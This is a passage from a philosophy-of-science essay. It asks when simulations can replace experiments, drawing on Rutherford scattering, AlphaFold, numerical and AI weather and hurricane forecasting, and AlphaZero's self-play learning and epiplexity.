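2. The programmer knows everything that the experimenters know, and nothing more. She is as skilled at programming as they are at experiments, and has all the computing power she needs.
3. She can code the mass, charge and speed of the alpha particles, the thickness of the foil, and the law of electric force.
4. The angles also depend on how positive charge is arranged inside an atom, which nobody knows. The program cannot calculate a single path until she has put some arrangement there.
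5. If she picks one arbitrarily, the output tells her nothing about gold. If she picks Thomson's, it tells her what Thomson's theory implies. If she picks one that fits earlier scattering results, she is relying on somebody's experiment.
6. The experimenters do not have to pick. Their gold already has the real arrangement, whatever that is, and it affects where the flashes appear.
7. The experiment therefore answers the question, and a simulation made with the same knowledge does not.

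The two calculations above show how much the result depends on step 4. Fewer than 1 particle in 10⁶⁰⁰ comes back if the program uses Thomson's atom, compared with about 1 in 45,000 if it uses Rutherford's. Both programs could be free of bugs and would fit what people knew in 1910 about the size, weight and charge of atoms, so running them for longer would not show which was right. Roush points out that Thomson and Rutherford had in effect already run both on paper.

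The same would be true of someone living inside the simulation. If designers in 1910 had built a virtual laboratory using Thomson's model of the atom, a brilliant physicist living there could have repeated Marsden's experiment for a lifetime without seeing one alpha particle bounce back, and would have had excellent evidence that atoms have no nucleus. By the data-processing inequality, experiments in that laboratory could not provide more information about real atoms than its designers had put in.

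A programmer could do better by simulating fifty different models of the atom and comparing each with Geiger and Marsden's counts. This is a good method that scientists often use, but the test would still depend on counts from an experiment with real gold.

### When the argument applies

Roush's claim that experiments are better than simulations covers only definite questions about the actual world. Simulations may well be better for exploring what is possible, designing things, or finding hypotheses worth testing. The two investigators must also start with the same background knowledge, since a programmer who already knows the answer can code it into the simulation.

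Finally, something unknown must affect the result, and the experimenters must be able to read the result without knowing what that something is. Geiger and Marsden could do this because a flash on the screen meant that an alpha particle had arrived, whatever atoms were like inside. If nothing unknown affects the result, a simulation is just as good. Roush says the experiment may still be worth doing, because we can have enough knowledge without knowing that we do. Crowther's results, for example, could have led a programmer in 1910 to believe that the arrangement of positive charge was already known.

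Whether a simulation can replace an experiment can therefore change over time. A student today can simulate alpha particles hitting gold and get the right pattern because physicists have since discovered the nucleus. Arnold (2011) similarly argues in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments* that only experiments and observations can test what he calls fundamental hypotheses, which known facts and laws neither imply nor rule out. His example is Thomas Young's double-slit experiment, which showed that light behaves as a wave. A simulation at the time would have shown waves or particles depending on which theory the programmer had used. Kepler's laws were also once fundamental in this sense, but Newton's theory of gravity made it possible to derive them.

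The argument has substance, though it can look almost too easy because nobody expects to calculate an answer from facts they do not have. The experimenters lacked the same facts and still got the answer.

### Does it matter that the gold is real gold?

The more popular explanation of why experiments are better than simulations is that they use the same material as the thing being studied. Roush quotes the economist and philosopher Mary Morgan, who wrote in 2005 that we are more justified in learning from an experiment because "the world and experiment share the same stuff." Francesco Guala argued in 2002 that sharing material helps because an experimenter can expect a sample to behave like the rest of the material without knowing how it works, while someone building a simulation has to specify how it works.

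Several philosophers deny that material is what counts. Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, argues that a simulation study is itself a material experiment, because a computer is a physical object and the scientist intervenes on it. This is true, but it doesn't help the programmer of 1910, whose computer would be made of silicon and not gold. Parker's stronger point is that similarity matters only in the respects relevant to the question. A tank of moist air is made of the same material as the weather but would still be a poor way to forecast a storm. Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, also rejects the material explanation, and holds that experiments and simulations differ in the background knowledge scientists use to argue that their results apply outside the study.

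Because this explanation fails, Parker and Winsberg deny that experiments are superior in general. Roush agrees with them about material but still thinks experiments are superior. A tyre and a ball can both be made of rubber, yet they roll and bounce differently, so sharing a material does not guarantee similar behaviour. Geiger and Marsden needed a *natural kind*, a class whose members resemble each other even in ways that nobody has discovered yet. Gold is an excellent example because, apart from differences between isotopes, all gold atoms share the same internal properties, including those that were unknown in 1910.

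Jade is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both can be green, and jadeite can also be lavender. To predict the density of a piece of green jadeite, it is better to weigh lavender jadeite than green nephrite, because lavender jadeite is the same mineral, even though the nephrite looks more like the green piece. Factories can make reliable kinds too. Testers who drive on a few tyres of one model can tell customers how the others will grip, even if the rubber recipe is secret, because the manufacturer makes them all the same way.

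Morgan might reply that "the same stuff" was just a loose name for this. The two ideas coincide for gold, so the dispute there is mostly about words, but they differ when scientists generalise further. Rutherford wanted a conclusion about all atoms, and a sample of gold is not a sample of aluminium. His theory implied that the number of returning particles, divided by the atomic weight to the power 3/2, should be the same for every metal. For the eight metals that Geiger and Marsden had tried, the results ran from 208 to 250 on the scale he used, with an average of 233. These similar results gave him a reason to treat atoms in general as one kind for this purpose, which calling them all "matter" would not have done.

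The programmer of 1910 also knew that gold atoms are all alike. The experimenters could use this fact to generalize from one foil to all gold, but she could not use it to simulate an atom.

### Objections

The most practical objection is that investigators can almost never choose between experiment and simulation under equal conditions. Nobody can experiment on a black hole or a spare climate, and infecting people with a dangerous disease to see what happens would be wrong. Roush accepts this, but thinks the comparison should still affect decisions about which experiments to make possible. Governments have debated for decades whether to destroy the last official stocks of the smallpox virus. As long as parts of its biology are unknown, destroying it would make some questions impossible to answer, because answering them requires the virus itself. A simulated virus would therefore not be a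 full replacement, though this does not show that keeping the real one is worth the danger.

Experiments also rest on assumptions of similarity. A drug tested on mice in place of patients, for instance, may be safe for the mice and still damage a human liver. Roush answers that the experimenter assumes less than the simulator does. The experimenter assumes only that mice and patients react alike, while the simulator has to describe the reaction in detail. Roush is right about that, but a modest assumption can still be false. If mice and humans differ in the one enzyme that matters, the experiment will clearly show how mice react, but a simulation of the human enzyme might be a better guide to how patients will. Roush can reply only that mice and humans were then not the same kind for that question, which researchers often learn only afterwards.

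Some simulations do provide knowledge that no feasible experiment could. Arnold describes a calculation of how hydrogen atoms in outer space "tunnel" through energy barriers, a quantum effect that lets them react when they would otherwise have too little energy. At such low temperatures the process is too slow to measure in a laboratory. Chemists can calculate it because they trust quantum mechanics, and the result suggested that tunnelling helps to explain why molecular hydrogen is enriched in space. This does not conflict with Roush's argument, because the chemists already had the law that governs the process, which physicists had learned from experiments.

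Parke (2014) objects more generally to judging a study by whether it is an experiment or a simulation, at least in the broad sense of "simulation". This is sensible advice for reading a particular paper, since a careless experiment is worth less than a careful simulation. It is weaker as an objection to Roush, who compares the two methods only when they are applied to the same question with equal skill.

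### Proteins: a program that learned from measurements

Proteins provide a harder test, because people can now use programs to answer questions about them that once required experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. For decades, biologists had to measure these shapes, for example by growing crystals of the protein and shining X-rays through them, and a single structure could take years.

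In 2017 Roush discussed programs that simulate protein folding itself. The programs apply Newton's equations to the atoms and move them forward in tiny time steps. Scientists know a lot about single atoms but less about the combined forces in a long chain surrounded by water, so they approximate those forces. They check whether the simulated protein folds at the measured speed and ends in the measured shape. If it does, they have some reason to trust the simulated intermediate stages, which nobody could observe in atomic detail in a real protein. A real protein folds without anyone having to model its forces, and Roush thinks these researchers would clearly prefer to watch real proteins if they could.

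AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network that takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its finished shape. It does not imitate folding step by step, so it is not a simulation in the sense used here. In a blind contest in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as measurements. It has since predicted more than 200 million structures, far more than anyone could have measured.

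This seems to contradict step 4 of Roush's argument. Nobody at DeepMind knew a formula that leads from a sequence to a shape, and nobody had to make one up. The network learned the relation during training from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven measured structures. The archive held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold, and has since grown to roughly a quarter of a million. AlphaFold also compares the sequences of related proteins from many species, because two positions that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded protein. Biologists had to read those sequences from real organisms.

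So step 4 is too strong for programs that learn. A programmer can leave an unknown factor unspecified if she has enough measurements that already reflect its effect. With a modern network and Geiger and Marsden's counts for seven metals, she could probably have predicted the count for the eighth without any idea of a nucleus. Roush's main claim still holds, because the network would have needed the results of their experiments.

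AlphaFold does worse on cases unlike those in its archive, as we would expect if it depends on the archive in this way. AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, tends to be less accurate when a protein and its partner resemble nothing in its training data. Programs of this kind have also had trouble with proteins that switch between shapes and with those that have no stable shape, which are rare in an archive built largely from crystals.

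A hypothetical case is closer to the programmer's problem. Suppose a chemist takes a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and fills the pocket where the ATP sits by replacing the amino acids that line it with bulkier ones. A program trained on many related proteins with ATP in that pocket might still put it there, even if its atoms then overlapped with the protein's. A chemist who made the altered protein and added ATP could get the right answer without having seen any related proteins, because two real atoms cannot occupy the same space.

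## Weather forecasts: how a simulation can yield new knowledge

A weather forecaster's problem is almost the opposite of the one Roush gave the programmer of 1910. Physicists have known the main laws that govern moving air for more than a century, so the forecaster doesn't need a new law to predict tomorrow's temperature. She lacks particular facts, such as the current temperature, humidity and wind over the whole planet. But someone who reads her forecast tonight can learn something about tomorrow that nobody has observed yet. Weather forecasting is therefore probably the best case for the claim that simulations give us new knowledge of nature.

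### From equations to a forecast

A numerical forecast starts from a few equations. Newton's laws describe how pressure, gravity and friction accelerate air on a rotating planet. Other equations track the mass of air and water, and how compression and condensation warm the air.

Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the real atmosphere, so the computer moves forward in small steps, as Beisbart's program did with the piece of gum, but for many places at once. Programmers represent the atmosphere as a three-dimensional grid of points. In the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the points are about 9 kilometres apart on 137 levels, nearly a billion in all. For each point, the computer works out how the air will change over the next few minutes, given the values there and nearby. Then it updates all the values and starts again.

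A thundercloud can fit between two grid points, but modellers still have to account for it because clouds heat the air around them and shade the ground. They do this with rules of thumb called *parametrizations*. One might give the average rainfall for air at a certain temperature and humidity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modellers may set the numbers in such rules using considerations from outside mathematics and theory. In practice, they often adjust these numbers until the forecasts improve, so even the "laws" in a weather model include things people learned by watching the weather.

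### Where the starting values come from

The equations describe how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They hold for both a calm morning in Denmark and a stormy one, so nobody could work out from them alone which one is happening. A forecaster could try to calculate this morning's weather from last week's, but then she would need to know last week's weather.

Observations alone are not enough to start a forecast either. The starting state needs temperature, wind and humidity at every grid point, which comes to several billion numbers. Weather services have tens of millions of usable observations a day, and these are much denser in some places than others. In a process called *data assimilation*, forecasters fill the gaps with their previous forecast and use the new observations to correct it.

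The simplest case involves only one number. Suppose the last forecast gave 20 °C for a weather station this morning, and such forecasts are typically wrong by 2 degrees. The station's thermometer reads 17 °C and is typically wrong by 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best way to combine the numbers is

x = f + K(y − f), where K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_y²)

Here f is the forecast, y is the reading, and σ_f and σ_y are their typical errors. K is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the estimate is 20 − 0.8 × 3 = 17.6 °C. Its typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either the forecast or the thermometer.

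The same method can correct the forecast for places where nobody measured anything. Suppose that when the forecast is too warm at the station, it also tends to be too warm over a lake 50 kilometres away, but by half as much. After lowering the forecast temperature at the station by 2.4 degrees, the program lowers it over the lake by 1.2.

Weather services repeat this several times a day, so each starting state also contains information from older observations. If a ship measures a storm on Monday, the simulation calculates how the storm moves, and the measurement improves Tuesday's starting state in a part of the ocean with no ships. The simulation carries the information to a place and time where somebody can use it, though it creates no information about the storm.

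More observations should therefore make forecasts better. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that, from 2021 to 2025, the US National Hurricane Center predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately when warnings or watches were in force on the US coast. They think the main reason is extra data, for example from aircraft that fly into the storms. This is plausible, though storms near the coast may also be easier to predict for other reasons.

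If the observations stopped, the program would be a closed system. It would keep producing realistic weather, with snow in winter and hurricanes in September, but within weeks its output would match the actual weather no better than the weather from any other year would.

### How quickly errors grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to extend a run of a simple weather simulation, so he restarted it from the middle. He typed in 0.506 from a printout, but the computer had been using 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, then drifted until, by the second simulated month, the two no longer resembled each other.

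Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a forecast double every two days. If the starting error is e₀, measured as a fraction of the largest possible error, then after t days it has grown to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2)

With a starting error of one thousandth, the forecast becomes useless when 2^(t/2) reaches 1,000, which takes about 20 days. Making every instrument ten times more accurate would add only 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement would add another 6.6. Forecasting the weather a year ahead would require a starting error of about 1 part in 10⁵⁵, while the atmosphere contains only about 10⁴⁴ molecules.

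The real limit is probably shorter, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than this. Many meteorologists put it at roughly two weeks for day-to-day weather. A faster computer can use a finer grid, which reduces errors in the calculation, but it can't recover temperatures that nobody measured.

### A forecast as an argument

How can such a calculation give anybody knowledge? Beisbart's answer in 2012 was that running a simulation amounts to working through an argument. For a weather forecast, the argument looks like this:

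1. At six o'clock this morning, the temperature at the first grid point was 17.6 °C, and so on for all the other starting values.
2. The atmosphere changes as if somebody were applying the program's algorithm to these values.
3. Therefore, at six o'clock tomorrow morning, the temperature at the first grid point will be about 14 °C, and so on.

The word "about" is there because computers round numbers. If a program adds 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰, for example, the result may be just 10¹⁰. The exact output might therefore contradict the premises, but an approximate version of it still follows from them. The run itself establishes only that the conclusion holds if the premises are true, and someone who doubts the premises can still accept that.

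If Beisbart is right, a patient person could in principle work through the same argument by hand, without a computer. Lewis Fry Richardson tried this during the First World War. He took the weather over Europe on the morning of 20 May 1910 and spent about six weeks calculating how it would change over six hours at two places. He calculated that the air pressure near Munich would rise by 145 hectopascals, several times the difference between a fine day and a severe storm, but the real pressure hardly changed.

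The meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated the calculation on a computer and got almost the same number. When he smoothed the starting values to remove an unrealistic mismatch between wind and pressure, the same method gave a change of less than 1 hectopascal. This showed that Richardson's reasoning was essentially sound and that the error came from his starting values.

Beisbart also claims that somebody actually carries out the argument when the program runs. The computer has no beliefs, so Beisbart uses the idea of the "extended mind", on which a person and a tool can form a single thinking system. Buzzoni, in *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments in scientific knowledge*, objects that laboratory equipment could then count as part of a mind too, which would erase the difference between simulating and experimenting. This is a fair objection to the extended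 mind, but the argument view doesn't need that idea, because a forecast is only as good as the argument one could write down for it, whoever or whatever does the reasoning.

I don't think the argument view turns knowledge of nature into mere logic, which is Buzzoni's other worry. Logic connects the premises to the conclusion, but the first premise contains millions of measurements, and anyone can check the conclusion against a thermometer the next day.

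### What is new about the conclusion?

Beisbart argues, much as Simon does, that a forecast of tomorrow's temperature is new even if the premises already imply it, at least in the sense that nobody believed it before. If critics who say the forecast tells us nothing new have a stronger kind of novelty in mind, Beisbart thinks they should explain what it is.

Parker's 2020 paper describes a stronger kind, in which the result rests on evidence the person did not already have, as with the woman who read the forecast of 22 °C. Parker argues that a simulation result is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence that somebody has collected other evidence, so people can learn from it much as they learn from an expert's advice.

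If a meteorologist already had every observation and every line of the program in her head, Beisbart would say that she learned something by finishing the calculation, while Parker would say that she only drew out what she already had. But nobody can keep billions of numbers in mind, so a forecast can be new in Parker's sense even to the people who run the model, unless we treat the whole weather service as a single knower.

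Parker's account also explains why agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models that both predict rain started from largely the same observations, so a bad satellite reading could cause the same error in both.

### Is the algorithm right?

A valid argument can have false premises, and Beisbart's account does not explain why we should believe premise 2, that the atmosphere behaves as if it followed the algorithm. He leaves that to validation, which he thinks one could also set out as arguments.

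Many simulations rest on assumptions that scientists know are not strictly true. Some simulations of fluids include an "eddy viscosity", an artificial stickiness that smooths out sudden jumps the computer could not handle. Beisbart suggests reading this assumption as a claim that the fluid behaves roughly as if it had this property. That could well be true, but scientists can only find out how rough the match is by comparing the simulation with real fluids.

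Engineers usually divide the checking into two jobs. Verification means checking that the computer solves the equations accurately enough, and validation means checking that the equations are good enough for the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Winsberg doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, because modellers sometimes choose equations partly to cancel out errors caused by the grid.

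The history of weather models supports Winsberg. In 1956 Norman Phillips simulated the general circulation of the atmosphere and got realistic winds, but after about a month of simulated time the run broke down. Akio Arakawa later solved the problem by rewriting the equations for the grid so that the energy of the flow could not grow without limit. It is hard to say whether his change corrected the mathematics or the model of the air.

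Forecasters find out every day whether they were right. Someone who simulates the formation of a galaxy can't check the result by watching one form, because that takes far too long. So the success of weather forecasts is a good reason to trust them, but a much weaker reason to trust simulations in general.

### Is it an experiment or an instrument?

Some philosophers think the argument view makes simulations sound too much like armchair reasoning. Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe argued in 2001 that a properly used simulation model is a scientific instrument for probing the real world and "just another source of empirical data". On their view, a model can play this role when the right formal relations hold between the real system, the model and the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that hardly any real simulation meets such strict conditions.

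Much of the work in particle physics and astronomy begins after the detector or telescope has collected the data. Scientists put the readings into a theoretical model, vary the parameters and see what fits. Margaret Morrison argues that if this counts as experimenting, it is hard to explain why varying the parameters of a simulation should not. Anyone who rejects simulations because they involve adjusting a model seems to have to reject much respectable physics as well.

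Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, replies that an experimenter must intervene on something and then observe how that same thing reacts. A forecaster does not intervene on the atmosphere. She intervenes on a computer, but she does not usually observe its circuits, and she may not even know which machine ran her program if she sent it to a large network. The program also determines how a simulated system reacts, rather than nature, as in an experiment. Beisbart proposes that simulations can *model* possible experiments, which would explain why the two feel so similar to the people who do them.

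Beisbart is right about the forecast itself, but data assimilation fits Norton and Suppe's description better. The air affects a thermometer, and the reading changes the program's numbers in a way that improves the estimate for a lake without a thermometer. This is an indirect measurement of the lake. Morrison is also right that ordinary measurements rely on models, since a satellite records radiation and a program must convert it to a temperature. But once the last observation has gone in and the program starts calculating next Tuesday's weather, the atmosphere no longer affects the numbers.

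In a 2023 book, Ramón Alvarado argued that a simulation is an instrument, like a telescope or a thermometer, rather than something to be compared with a model or an experiment. Trusting mathematics isn't enough reason to trust a machine that does mathematics, just as the reliability of arithmetic isn't enough reason to trust a particular accountant. Trust in the machine has to be based on its own record.

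Hurricane forecasters already work this way. In 2025 the main American and European physics-based models both used well-established laws of motion, yet their average errors for the position of Atlantic storms five days ahead were 671 and 323 kilometres respectively. Nobody could have learned the size of these errors from the laws alone. The Hurricane Center also uses a method that combines several models, giving weight to those that have done well and correcting their usual biases, as one might correct a thermometer that always reads a degree too high.

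I see little conflict between Alvarado and Beisbart. Beisbart explains what follows if the program is right about the atmosphere, and Alvarado explains how people find out whether to rely on the program.

### Can a simulation surprise us?

Morgan claims that simulations cannot surprise us as experiments do, and Parke replies that they often do. This may partly be a dispute about the word "surprise". Morgan distinguishes being surprised from being *confounded*. A model can surprise its maker by having consequences she did not foresee, but an experiment can also confound her by producing something her theory cannot explain at all.

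Lorenz was surprised. He first suspected a faulty vacuum tube, then realised that his equations magnified tiny differences. This was a discovery about his equations, but it took further work to show that the real atmosphere behaves similarly.

In 2017 the philosopher Adrian Currie defended Morgan's position with two changes. He defined surprise by the progress it brings instead of by how anyone feels, which answers Parke's complaint that a researcher's state of mind is a poor way to tell experiments from simulations. He also held that the surprise that matters comes from bringing theoretical knowledge into contact with the world.

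Hurricanes often surprise forecasters. In 2025, as Cangialosi and colleagues report, forecasters expected Tropical Storm Jerry to strengthen, and it didn't. They also underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it reached Mexico. Running the same models again on the same data would not have revealed either mistake. Parke is right that simulations can surprise people too, and Currie is right that this is usually a different kind of discovery from being surprised by the world. Both kinds are progress. Lorenz's discovery, which came from a simulation, changed meteorology, and in chess, where the rules are complete, every discovery is about what the rules imply.

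### Forecasts from an AI

Until recently, nearly all the best weather models calculated their forecasts from physical equations. Some of the best now learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained its hurricane model on nearly 20 terabytes of data about the global atmosphere and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model starts from current conditions and works forward step by step. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's specialised chips.

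Beisbart thought that a program that predicts with a black box would probably not count as a simulation. An AI weather model does imitate the atmosphere step by step, so it is a simulation in the sense used here, but the support for premise 2 changes. Nobody can break the algorithm down into statements about pressure and heat and check them separately, so the main reason to believe the premise is that the model's earlier forecasts were good. *Comparison of AI and NWP Models in Operational Severe Weather Forecasting* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this change as a move from deductive to inductive inference.

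They have been very good. Cangialosi and colleagues compared several models with the Hurricane Center's official forecasts for 2025. Converted to kilometres, the average errors in the predicted position of a storm were:

| | Atlantic, 2 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 2 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 77 | 321 | 72 | 162 |
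| Official forecast | 91 | 312 | 76 | 207 |
| European physics-based model | 121 | 323 | 100 | 252 |
| American physics-based model | 146 | 671 | 101 | 295 |
| Simple baseline | 354 | 794 | 276 | 748 |

The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, and DeepMind's model was not available for the first few storms. But the lead has lasted. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones at five days. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average about as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts.

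The simple baseline in the last row also comes from records of past storms. It uses the current storm's position and motion, but no information about the rest of the atmosphere. Its error two days ahead in the Atlantic was more than four times DeepMind's. Some of this gap must come from DeepMind's much better learning method, but no method could work out today's winds from records of old storms. Like competing models, DeepMind's needs a starting state that people have built from fresh observations.

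AI models find patterns in historical records that are too subtle for a person to find, as James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025). Most of the training data are *analyses*, the starting states that data assimilation produces, rather than observations alone. Where nobody took a measurement in 1985, the archive contains what a physics-based model calculated from measurements elsewhere. The AI models have therefore learned some of their physics from older simulations, and so indirectly from the people who wrote the equations.

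Google DeepMind's success shows that the archive and the starting states contained more usable information about hurricanes than physics-based models had extracted. The model's grid points are 28 kilometres apart, and many experts had thought that forecasting a storm's strength required a much finer grid. DeepMind admits that nobody fully understands why the model does so well at this resolution.

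Its forecasts of storms' strength have been less dominant than its forecasts of their position. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, its five-day forecasts of wind speed were off by an average of 31 kilometres an hour, compared with 22 for the best physics-based hurricane model. The European Centre's own AI model predicted the paths of storms in 2025 better than the Centre's physics-based model but, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), had basically no skill at predicting their strength. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models persistently tend to make storms too weak.

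A likely reason is that the strongest winds were missing from the training data. They blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and a coarse global archive smooths them out. A model trained only on such an archive will predict hurricanes that are too weak, however much computing power it has. DeepMind added the separate storm records, which include estimates of each storm's actual strength. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't prove that the extra records made the difference.

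Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this more directly in 2025. They removed all hurricanes of Category 3 or above from the archive and trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on the rest. These versions forecast ordinary weather about as well as versions trained on the full archive, but given the early stages of real Category 5 storms, they could not predict how strong the storms would become. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model still had some success there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A physics-based model with a fine enough grid can produce a Category 5 hurricane without any earlier example, because the same laws of motion apply to strong and weak storms.

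## Chess, Go and mathematics: learning where the rules are complete

An AI weather model needs records of real storms, because nobody could work out from first principles which storms have happened. A chess program needs no such records. People decided that bishops move diagonally, so a program with the correct rules contains everything there is to know about how bishops move. A game of chess on a computer is also a real game of chess, so there is no separate original that the simulation could misrepresent. The many consequences of the rules are all that is left to discover.

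### How AlphaZero learned

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with random moves and had no human games to study. Its main component is a neural network that takes a board position s and produces two outputs:

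(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, which are random at first. Training repeats four steps:

1. *Search.* Before each move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations, 800 times over. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not tried often. The share of attempts that each move received gives a second list of probabilities, π.
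2. *Self-play.* The program chooses a move using π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. *Retraining.* The program adjusts θ to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, by reducing l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The last term keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large.
4. *Repetition.* The adjusted network plays the next games.

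Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%. The search still tries it a few times, finds that it leads to good positions, and ends up using 60% of its attempts on it. Retraining moves the 2% towards 60%, so in similar positions the network will give the sacrifice a higher probability before any search, and the next search can start from that estimate.

At first the network's ratings are no better than guesses. But even random games sometimes end in checkmate, and the rules determine who won. The network can therefore learn to rate positions just before the end, then the positions that lead to those, and so on back towards the opening.

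DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. It adjusted each network 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time, or about 2.9 billion in total. For chess, the program played about 44 million games in about nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many.

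AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 to 40. Chess programmers complained that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish, but in a fairer match of 1,000 games, published by DeepMind in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Free chess programs have since become very strong by using neural networks.

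During training, AlphaZero also rediscovered the 12 most common human openings. People had developed these over centuries, through books and tournaments. In chess, at least, a program could do without this kind of culture, which Heylighen thought a sealed mind needed. However, *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each learned only that game. None of them could have predicted which blunders a tired grandmaster makes, because the rules don't include facts about people.

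### How can so much come out of a short rulebook?

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, yet Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's network ended up with megabytes of information. Standard theories of information don't easily explain where that information came from.

AlphaZero could gain no information by Claude Shannon's measure, which underlies the data-processing inequality, because the rules of chess already determine whether a given position is a win with perfect play. Applying a fixed procedure f to data X cannot add information, since H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). If the program's random choices all come from a 64-bit seed, the finished network contains at most 64 bits of Shannon information, however long it trains.

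*Kolmogorov complexity* applies to single objects. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million digits of π have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can calculate them. The same is true of AlphaZero's network, since a program containing the rules, the learning procedure and the starting number could print it. (Thousands of chips working in parallel would probably not produce exactly the same network twice, but careful engineers could fix that.)

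Both theories give the right answer for an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could read the rules and see at once how a perfect game ends. People can nearly do this with noughts and crosses, which has only a few thousand positions and ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. At the 70 million positions a second that Stockfish examined in the 2017 match, it would need more than 10²⁹ years to examine them all.

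The same gap appears in arithmetic. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and anyone who knows the number has, in Shannon's sense, all the information about those primes. Most people would still learn something if told that the primes are 83 and 97.

### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that depends on how much computing the learner can do. Let X be the data and T a time limit. Consider every program P that can generate data of this kind, and give the probability of any particular example, within the time T. A good program is short and also makes the data easy to predict. The best one, P*, is the program that minimises

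|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The two parts of the minimum are then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can pick up. H_T is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to that learner. A million tosses of a fair coin have almost no epiplexity, because the best program treats every sequence as equally likely and leaves a million bits unexplained. The output of a good random-number program has nearly the same epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for any learner too slow to tell it from real coin tosses, even though a short program produced it.

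One experiment by Finzi and colleagues uses cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. They took random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

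Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the model soon predicted perfectly, so there was little to learn. Under rule 30 the model made no progress, however long it trained. Under rule 54 it kept improving as it used more computing power, and the epiplexity was high. The three programs that made the data were almost identical and took the same amount of work to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a learner could use.

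A second experiment with rule 54 suggests that the model was learning the small patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways. A network that had to predict the last row directly seemed to learn more of these patterns as its compute increased. But with enough compute, a network that could write out the intermediate rows did better by just applying the rule, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. Chess concepts such as an exposed king probably have a similar origin, since a player who could calculate every line to the end would not need them. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine.

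The theory is still incomplete. Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, and the simpler of their two methods relies on a heuristic. They can prove that the epiplexity of some data grows without limit, but only logarithmically, far slower than the growth they estimate for natural data. Still, epiplexity resolves the puzzle about AlphaZero, because computation can give a limited learner new knowledge even though an unlimited one would have gained nothing.

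The data-processing inequality still applies here. If rule 54 were a bad model of a forest fire, a network could learn a lot of structure from it but nothing about forests.

### When can a closed system keep improving?

AlphaZero also counts against Heylighen's comparison of closed self-improvement to repeated square roots. It trained only on its own games and went from random moves to superhuman play. Its improvement must stop somewhere, because nobody can play better than perfectly, but a fixed point at perfect play would hardly count as stagnation.

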